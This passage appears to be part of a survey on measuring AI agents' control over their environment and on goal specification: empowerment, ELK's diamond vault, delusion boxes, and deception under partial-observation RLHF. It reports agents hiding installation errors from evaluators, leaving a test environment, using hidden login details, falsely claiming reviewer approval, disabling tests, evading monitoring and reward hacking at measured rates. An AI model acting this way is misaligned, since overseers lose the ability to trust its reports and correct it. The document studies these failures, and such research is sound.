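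The agent always took the action that led to the highest estimated empowerment and had no other objective. Its behavior depended on how it could move. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and built staircases from the blocks. A flying agent cleared blocks out of its way. One that could neither climb nor fly mostly stayed where it was, because it couldn't have got back out of a hole.

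In another world, a stream of lava cut the agent off from most of the land. The agent usually picked up a block of earth, placed it over the lava and crossed. It also avoided the lava, even though there was no penalty for dying, because a dead agent can't affect anything and has an empowerment of zero. The agent only compared how many positions it could reach after each possible next action, though an observer might conclude that it wanted to reach the other side. These worlds were tiny and predictable, and the agent had a perfect model of them.

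Robots have continuous movements and readings, so counting no longer works. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, trained a neural network to approximate the effects of actions as

reading = G(s) · actions + noise

where G(s) is a table of numbers for how strongly each action affects each reading in state s. A known formula then gives the capacity. It is high when actions can push the readings in several independent directions by much more than the noise. With empowerment as the only reward, a simulated pendulum learned from images to swing up and balance, because gravity helps it reach many other positions from there. A one-legged robot learned to stay standing. In a third test, the researchers added empowerment to a reward for reaching a target. When they gave it more weight, the agent took a longer but wider tunnel.

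Empowerment values are harder to compare when sensor readings are continuous, because a figure in bits means little without the sensor's resolution. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that empowerment in this case depends on how finely the sensor measures, and can become infinite if there is no noise.

One agent's control can also come at another's expense. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) connected two simulated pendulums with an elastic tendon and had each maximise its own empowerment. A much stronger pendulum tended to hold itself upright and restrict the other, but when their strengths were similar, both could end up upright. In a flock of 125 agents that would normally align with their neighbours, the same objective produced two streams moving in opposite directions. The sensors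 measured only each pendulum's angle or each flock member's heading, so only control over those counted towards empowerment.

### Estimating the influence of language-model agents

Text creates another problem because many different sentences can describe the same state. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, converted observations and actions into lists of numbers and trained networks to pick out the true future of a situation from futures taken from other runs. One version received only the current observation, and the other also received the agent's action. They estimated the action's influence as the extra information it provides about the future.

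Unlike the original definition, this quantity uses the actions the agent tends to take rather than the best possible distribution of actions. *Active Inference* (2026) separates the control an environment allows, the control an agent believes it has and the control it can exercise. The estimate by Song and colleagues is closest to the control an agent actually exercises. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the estimate fell from 0.29 to 0.09 bits when the prompt no longer asked the model to reason before acting, although the possible moves were the same.

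The estimates correlated strongly with success in three of the four groups of web tasks, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth group, shopping, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the difficulty lay in reasoning about prices. Across all the web tasks, the correlation was only 0.39.

Some agents also scored highly for the wrong reasons. In 40% of its runs on a simulated copy of Reddit, a Qwen model left the test environment for external websites. It could reach many different pages there, which raised its score even though it failed the tasks. In a customer-service test, small models made up invalid tool calls that produced a variety of error messages. These counted as influence because they depended on the models' actions.

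### Control over things that matter to nobody

These failures follow from the definition of empowerment, which counts distinguishable outcomes without regard to their value. For example, a hundred different error messages count for more than one completed refund. Empowerment also doesn't measure what an agent wants. As Salge and colleagues point out in their 2013 introduction, an agent that maximises it won't seek out a desired state that offers few options.

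Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of human power based on attainable goals. For each goal g on a list, C(g) is the chance that the person would reach it if they tried, with later success counting for less. The measure adds these up:

power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

Someone who can reach any of four goals with certainty and without delay has a power of 2 bits. If each attempt succeeds only half of the time, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1 and the power is 0 bits, the same as for a single certain goal. Squaring the probabilities is a choice that favours reliable options. Without it, the four uncertain goals would give a power of 1 bit.

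*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, November 2026) compares the two measures. In its example, a person has three steps, four possible goals and a board with seven switches. A robot chooses whether the switches or the controls for the goals will work.

If the switches work, the person can flip one of seven or do nothing at each of three steps. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different sequences of events, or 9 bits of empowerment, but the person can't reach any of the four goals. If the goal controls work instead, the person can go to one of the four goals at one of three times, or never go. These 13 possibilities give only 3.70 bits, but they include reaching any of the goals. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the switches.

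The example is deliberately extreme, so the researchers also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises with attainable-goal power, and the average rank correlation was 0.58. Every outcome in these environments counted as a goal, so there were no useless switches to distort the empowerment score. In environments with many irrelevant details, the correlation could be much lower.

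The result of an action can also remain just as informative about a person's goal when they stop succeeding. Suppose a person has two goals, and pursuing either one succeeds 90% of the time. If someone rewires the controls so that each produces the other outcome, the person never succeeds, but an observer still learns 0.9 bits on average from the result about which goal they were pursuing. This example assumes that the person's behaviour stays fixed. In practice, people would probably notice the change and use the other control.

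The power measure has its own weaknesses. It depends on the list of goals, so a list of four goals can never give more than 2 bits, however much else a person can do. Estimating C(g) also requires a model of how the person would act. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that everyone can observe the full state, so they don't address whether a person can check that a goal has been reached. They don't claim that either measure is a safe objective for an AI system.

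### One agent before and after it can pay

The same calculations work for a software agent. Suppose an agent shopping for the tomato grower can open any of 32 pages in an online shop but can't buy anything. Seven of the eight goals on the list are orders for different products, and the eighth is no order.

Opening a page gives the agent one of 32 readings, so its one-step empowerment is 5 bits, even though it has changed nothing in the shop except perhaps a visitor log. The agent can attain only the goal of having no order, so its power is 0 bits.

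The agent then gains a payment tool that can order any of the seven products. The tool may return either a receipt that names the product or the same "request sent" message for every order. The table leaves out failed payments and delays.

| Measure, in bits | No payment tool | Payment with receipts | Payment with identical messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, all readings | 5.00 | 5.29 | 5.04 |
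| Empowerment, order messages only | 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Power over the eight goals | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Empowerment measured over all sensor readings barely changes when the agent gets the payment tool, because seven receipts add little to 32 pages. If the sensor covers only order messages, the tool raises empowerment from 0 to 3 bits, which agrees with the power measure. If all order messages are identical, the agent can still order any product but can't check which one it ordered, which lowers empowerment but not power.

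A more flexible payment tool makes the opposite error possible. If the agent can send any amount up to $1,000 in whole cents and read the account balance, it can produce 100,001 different balances, or 16.6 bits. About 6.6 of these bits come from the choice of cents, which would rarely matter to the grower.

Song and colleagues measured a comparable gain in access by removing the automatic login from a simulated shop's administration site. GPT-4o, with a one-step memory, found the username and password on a hidden page and logged in in 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid login details had an average estimated influence of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. The measure estimates mutual information, which can't be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error, but the difference was statistically significant. The measure could help flag when an agent gains access to something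 new, even if nobody listed that kind of access in advance.

Approval rules can matter as much as the tool itself. Some consumer agents with connected accounts need the user's confirmation for each purchase. If the grower would approve only a heater, the shopping agent can achieve two of the eight goals, and its power falls from 3 bits to 1.

A one-step calculation also leaves out what the agent could do with its purchases. If it orders a motor for the vents and the grower installs it, the agent gains an actuator. Over a horizon of weeks, the payment tool could add far more control than the table shows. Neither measure predicts whether the agent will use the payment tool, because an agent that never spends money and one that empties the account immediately can have the same empowerment.

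## Which goals can be specified and learned from limited signals

Whether an agent with a payment tool orders a heater or empties the account depends on its goal. Developers shape goals largely through rewards, which they can compute only from what some channel records.

### A diamond and a picture of a diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's actuators. Its central part is a network that predicts what the camera will show next from the images so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search program picks the actions whose predicted video scores highest.

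Suppose one plan stops a thief, while another lets the thief take the diamond but leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. If the two videos are identical, then for any reward R computed from the video

R(video of the guarded diamond) = R(video of the picture)

For someone who has only the video, these are indistinguishable states, and no choice of R can separate them.

The reward therefore can't distinguish the goal of keeping the diamond from the goal of keeping a diamond on camera. If nobody fakes the image during training, a system with either goal earns the same reward in every episode. Which goal it learns depends on how the network generalises to new cases. If fakes occur and nobody notices them, the reward favours the wrong goal. For example, if guarding the diamond keeps it in view 90% of the time and a fake picture fools the camera 99% of the time, guarding earns an average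 reward of 0.90 and faking earns 0.99.

Similarly, Xie and Alanwar's robot policy could have learned to follow either the coloured squares or the written instructions, because the training data were consistent with both. When the two later disagreed, it almost always followed the instructions.

More sensors can help. A scale under the diamond would expose the picture, though not a glass copy of the same weight. Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a system capable of sufficiently complex plans might fool every sensor. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors as protection against one's own AI system. They want a method that works even in the worst case, but an extra sensor may be enough for a system that can't plan around several at once.

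The vault's network may have the information that the reward lacks. The network has to represent the picture in front of the lens somehow to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training an additional part of the network, a *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

But people can supply reliable answers only for cases they understand. One possible reporter translates what the network represents into human terms. Another predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Both answer every easy question correctly, so they have the same training loss. They differ only when the video fools people. If the labelers make mistakes, the second reporter fits the training data better. The training signal again can't select the reporter that the developers want.

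### The delusion box

The vault example leaves open what a trained system will aim at. Theorists can avoid this uncertainty by studying imaginary agents whose goals are written into their code. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave such agents a *delusion box*, which lets an agent change its observations before it receives them:

o = d(oₑ)

Here oₑ is the observation the environment sends, d is a program the agent chooses, and o is what the agent receives. A greenhouse assistant with a delusion box could turn every thermometer reading into 24°C.

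The first of their four agents maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that is part of its observations. With the box, it can set this reward to 1 forever. Let P be the probability, according to the agent, that it has a working box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P on average, and not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

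P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.8, this threshold is 83%, and the agent can reach it by exploring its environment.

The second agent has to produce a certain series of observations, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If the box can produce them in one step and the real work takes ten steps, the agent uses the box when P exceeds 2⁻⁹, or about 0.2%. The third agent gets utility from predicting its observations correctly, so it programs the box to output something predictable.

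Only the fourth agent avoids constant use of the box. It seeks observations that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and the box would cut it off from the part of the world it hasn't learned about yet. But it would be no use to the grower, because its utility doesn't depend on the tomatoes.

Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments rather than full proofs. They also assume that the agent compares all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected utility. A policy trained with reinforcement learning need not work this way. Rewards change its network during training, but the network may not represent the reward or aim at it. If the policy never tampered with a thermometer during training, no reward has made tampering more likely. The delusion box is more relevant to systems that search for plans with high predicted scores, as the vault does,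 and to training in which a policy tampers by chance and is rewarded for it.

### Utility defined over an inferred world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a different kind of goal to avoid the delusion box. The agent first uses its history h, which contains its past actions and observations, to find the most probable model of its environment:

λ(h) = the model q with the highest P(h | q) · ρ(q)

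The prior probability ρ(q) is higher for simpler models. The agent then computes its utility from the hidden states z of this model, weighted by their probabilities:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, λ(h)) · u(h, z)

For the vault, the utility could be 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it is not. Then u(h) is the probability that the diamond is there, given everything the agent has done and observed. Suppose this probability is 60%, and a clear camera image would normally raise it to 99%. If the agent has put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, its history includes that action. The camera will now show a diamond whether or not the real one is there, so the image is no longer evidence, the probability stays at 60%, and the agent gains nothing by faking the image.

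This works only if the agent's model correctly represents the effects of the picture. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard acknowledges that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. He also argues from two small examples and doesn't prove that any broad class of agents would avoid the box.

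Defining the utility function before the agent has learned its model is a harder problem. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as descriptions, images or tables of numbers, and having it look for matching structures in the learned model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. A wrong match could be worse. For example, photographs of diamonds match both diamonds and pictures of diamonds, so the matching procedure has to distinguish between the two, which the reward couldn't do.

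### When an agent's concepts change

A correct match can also stop working when the agent improves its model, because the agent's goal refers to things in the old model that the new one may not contain. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. For example, an agent that has learned classical physics may aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects in its model, so it has no obvious way to evaluate its goal.

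De Blanc's solution is to translate the goal. A map φ gives, for each state in the new model, the probabilities of the old states it corresponds to, and the new state's utility is the average of theirs:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(old state | s) · U_old(old state)

A program searches for this map and a second one in the opposite direction. It chooses the pair that lets each model most accurately predict the other's movements and sensor readings.

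In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right and sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the program, with rounded values. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the third cell.

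| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to | Utility, goal is the right end | Utility, goal is the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates well because the agent can sense the right end in both models. The other goal, reaching the third cell, is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which cell the designer would have wanted in the new corridor. In the old corridor, the third cell was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, these descriptions fit different cells, and the map gives more weight to the one next to the right end.

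De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it would take far too much computation for large models. He also notes that a goal defined by sensor readings would avoid the crisis, since the readings keep their meaning when the agent's model changes. But an agent can satisfy such a goal with a delusion box, so a designer who wants the agent's goal to be about the world itself has to solve the translation problem.

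### Can training point a system at things in the world?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues more generally that nobody knows how to use loss functions, sensory inputs and rewards to make a system aim at particular things in its environment, rather than at fairly simple functions of its sensor data and rewards. Much as in the diamond example, he reasons that no known function of a webcam image guarantees that the world outside the image is safe, however good the image looks.

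Yudkowsky thinks human ratings don't solve this either. A sufficiently capable system could get high ratings by deceiving or replacing the raters. People also make systematic errors, so a system that learns to predict their ratings perfectly will learn the errors too. But he concedes that a system could come to aim at things in the world by accident, and that humans at least partly do.

A person's concept of death forms as the brain learns, and genes can't specify in advance which brain cells will represent it. Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, infers that genes can't directly build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and causes fear. Genes can connect circuits to the senses, for example to make faces with certain features rewarding. Yet most people care about other people, not only about the sight of them. If genes can't tie rewards directly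 to learned concepts, simple built-in rewards combined with learning must be enough to produce such goals.

Genes might be able to access a concept if it always formed in the same part of the brain. Turner's main evidence against this comes from people born blind. Their brains organise some functions very differently, so a circuit wired to the place where the concept of a person usually forms would probably miss it. If caring about others depended on that circuit, people born blind should lack an important source of that care. Turner put the chance that genes can access several interesting mental events at under 4%, raised it to 8% after a discussion, and later lowered it to 3%.

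Commenters on the essay suggested two ways genes might still manage it. Genes could build a simple detector that roughly matches the right thing at the right time and leave the rest to learning. Goslings, for example, follow a large moving object they encounter soon after hatching, which is usually their mother. Genes could also rely on signals from inside the body, such as hunger, which older control systems already regulate. If these suggestions are right, Turner is wrong about what genes can do, but the case against Yudkowsky becomes stronger, because limited signals could then point at things in the world by design.

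Yudkowsky is right that a reward computed from observations will be the same in any two worlds that produce the same observations. But it doesn't follow that a trained system will aim at the observations, since developers have no reliable way to produce that goal either. A language model may also learn much about diamonds from text before it gets any rewards, and later training could connect a goal to its concept of diamonds. Researchers can even locate and strengthen some concepts after training, as Chlapanis and colleagues did in the Gemma models, but they are still far from being able to choose a model's goal.

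Turner's example shows that limited signals can produce goals about the world, but not that a developer could choose which ones. People also take drugs for the sensation, and they differ a great deal in what they care about. Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from human history, noting that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people invented contraception. They may both be right, since the signals that shaped people led to goals about the world, but these differ from what evolution selected for. A developer who wants a system to protect a diamond needs it to learn that particular goal.

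### When evaluators see only part of what happened

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers or runs, a model learns a reward that explains their choices, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to increase this reward. The usual method assumes that people know everything relevant about the runs they compare. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when people see only part of a run, as when a user rates an assistant's answer without reading the web pages it draws on.

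Let G be the true total reward of a run, and G_obs the total that an evaluator expects after seeing only the observations. If each state always produces the same observation, standard RLHF learns to maximise G_obs. A policy's average results by these two measures are J and J_obs. Two further averages describe the evaluator's errors:

E⁺ = average of max(0, G_obs − G)

E⁻ = average of max(0, G − G_obs)

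E⁺ measures how much the evaluator overestimates a policy's runs, and E⁻ measures how much the evaluator underestimates them. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if its E⁺ and J_obs are both higher, so it looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more. It shows *overjustification* if its E⁻ and J are both lower, meaning the evaluator underestimates it less but its true result is worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

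They prove that if a policy is best according to RLHF but not in truth, it must show at least one of these faults relative to any truly best policy that RLHF would not choose. The proof rests on a simple identity:

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that RLHF prefers raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side increases. The right side must increase too, which requires E⁺ to rise or E⁻ to fall. The theorem concerns only what the policy does and what evaluators conclude from it, so it doesn't imply any intention to deceive.

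### An installation with hidden errors

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant has installed the drivers for a graphics chip and can now try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The assistant can run the installation normally, run it with a setting that discards error messages, or stop, and the evaluator sees only a log.

Suppose not trying is worth 0, failing with a visible error is worth −5, and failing with a discarded error is worth −6. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the assistant either never tried or failed and discarded the error. An evaluator who thinks these are equally likely scores the log 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0 = −3.

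| Outcome | True value | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, error visible | −5 | −5 |
| Failure, error discarded | −6 | −3 |
| Not tried | 0 | −3 |

A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant discards errors. If half of all installations fail, discarding errors raises the average score the evaluator gives by 1 point but lowers the true average by 0.5, so RLHF trains the assistant to discard them. The evaluator overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, so the average overestimate across all installations, E⁺, is 1.5, which matches the result of the paper's experiment.

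Hiding errors stops improving the score if the evaluator is suspicious enough. If the evaluator assigns probability p to a missing message meaning a hidden failure, a log with a missing message scores −6p. This is worse than the −5 for showing the error when p is above 5/6, or about 83%.

But suspicion can also cause the opposite problem. Suppose the evaluator's p is 90% and only one installation in ten succeeds, so the assistant should stop after the drivers. If it stops, the log looks the same as a hidden failure, and the evaluator scores it −5.4. If it tries the installation openly, it gets −5 nine times out of ten and a better score otherwise. RLHF therefore trains it to attempt an installation that will probably fail. This is overjustification, because the assistant accepts a worse result to avoid looking dishonest. E⁻ falls from 5.4 to 0.

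### When a model of the evaluator removes the ambiguity

Part of the problem is that RLHF treats evaluators as if they had seen everything. If developers knew what evaluators believe after each possible log, they could look for a reward that explains the choices of someone with those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices then determine the true totals, up to a constant, except for an *ambiguity*:

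ker B ∩ im Γ

Γ converts rewards for individual states into totals for whole runs, and im Γ contains every set of totals it can produce. B converts these totals into the totals the evaluator expects after seeing each log, and ker B contains every change to the totals that leaves these expectations the same. The ambiguity therefore consists of changes to the reward that would never affect the evaluator's choices. If zero is the only such change, modelling the evaluator removes the ambiguity. This assumes unlimited comparisons and a correct model of how people choose.

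In the CUDA example, some ambiguity remains. If the evaluator thinks that half of the successful installations had error messages switched off, valuing every success at 5 would lead them to the same choices as valuing a success at 0 with error messages on and 10 with them off. A system that inferred the second set of values would learn to switch off error messages, even with a correct model of the evaluator. More comparisons of the same logs wouldn't resolve the ambiguity.

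In the paper's other example, which has no such ambiguity, an assistant can install NumPy, a Python library, with a default setting that logs only errors or a verbose setting that produces a long log the user doesn't want. If the evaluator has little trust in silent logs, standard RLHF trains the assistant to choose the verbose setting. But with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs, the comparisons contain enough information to recover the user's preference for the default setting.

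Lang and colleagues tested two versions of each example with simulated evaluators. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four cases, while the method that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. That method failed in the CUDA case with the 50% suspicion. The researchers attributed one of its successes, in another CUDA case with some remaining ambiguity, to luck.

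If there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred totals. But these beliefs are hard to determine, because they differ between people and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex system. The researchers suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that matter to those people. In principle, an evaluator who knew exactly how a policy behaves and reasoned perfectly could rate it correctly without any log.

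### Giving evaluators tools

Tools can help an evaluator by processing the log or by adding to it. A program that summarises the log can help when the evidence is there but hard to find among thousands of lines. It can't distinguish a hidden failure from an installation that the assistant never tried, because both leave the same log. A tool that lists the commands the assistant ran supplies the missing information. The evaluator can then give a hidden failure its true value of −6, so the assistant no longer benefits from hiding errors.

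The evaluator doesn't have to check every run. If the tool checks a share c of the runs at random, a hidden failure scores on average

−6c − 3(1 − c)

This is below −5 once c is more than two thirds. If the evaluator scores a discovered cover-up at −20, checking about 12% of runs is enough. The calculation assumes the assistant can't tell which runs will be checked and that the evaluator still gives unchecked runs −3. Lang and colleagues mention a similar idea, combining a few evaluations that use full information and take more effort with many that use partial information and take less.

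An agent's final result can leave out important information about how the agent reached it. NIST, the US standards agency, used software to search records of earlier agent tests for cheating, and people confirmed every case it reported. Some agents had solved tasks using information they were not supposed to have. NIST warns that the software may have missed cases, so its figures cover only detected cases and are not absolute measures of how often any model cheats.

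Similar problems occur outside tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% and evading monitoring in about another 2%. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, and others reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then disabled them anyway. A user who read only the agent's final message could easily have missed this.

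These reviews support giving evaluators access to the full record, but they don't measure how training a model on their findings would change it. Such training could backfire. Yudkowsky warns in MIRI's essay that training against a detector of bad reasoning partly favours bad reasoning that is harder to detect. A checking tool also only gives the evaluator another signal. If the assistant can alter the list of commands it ran, the evaluator can't rely on that list to show what the assistant did.

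### How often agents cheat

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score through a strategy that the designers didn't intend. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents do this across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these results:

| Model | Runs with cheating, % |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
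| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

With only 25 scenarios, a few unusual ones could change the order of models with similar rates, but they couldn't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Current training methods therefore don't inevitably produce frequent cheating. But even a low rate adds up over many tasks. An agent with 100 independent opportunities to cheat has a 55% chance of cheating at least once if its rate is 0.8%, and a 98% chance if its rate is 4.1%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as recommending a rate very close to zero for this reason.

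Gray Swan, quoted by TechRadar, says that models often learn to cheat in training, when passing a check earns a reward even if the model skipped the work. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, likewise concludes that successful cheating during training reinforces the behaviour, and adds that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck.

Cheating rates measure behaviour, which is compatible with several goals. A model that cheats may be aiming for a high score, but it may also have misinterpreted what the task allows, or be repeating a habit that was rewarded in earlier coding exercises. A low rate is also ambiguous, because a model whose goal is to do the task properly will avoid shortcuts, but so may one whose goal is only to appear honest, if it predicts that someone will check.

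Varying the test conditions can help explain why a model cheats. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* compared several older models and found that OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most. It often cheated even when the instructions forbade it, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely. But small changes to the prompts greatly affected the models' behaviour, so any single measured rate of cheating depends partly on the prompt's wording.

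Training also affects how often models exploit shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that take several tool calls and offer shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with a scoring function. The models exploited shortcuts at rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and the rates varied sharply with the type of post-training. These rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's because the models and shortcuts were different.

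*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* provides the most direct evidence on how cheating generalises. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on examples of cheating that caused only minor harm. Its cheating rate then rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where it could cheat only by causing significant harm. In a second experiment, they trained it only on tasks without oversight, and its cheating rate rose from 23% to 50% on tasks where cheating required evading oversight. The examples in the first experiment fitted a rule to cheat only when little harm results, but the model mostly didn't learn that restriction. It might have learned a different rule if it had discovered the cheating itself through reinforcement learning.
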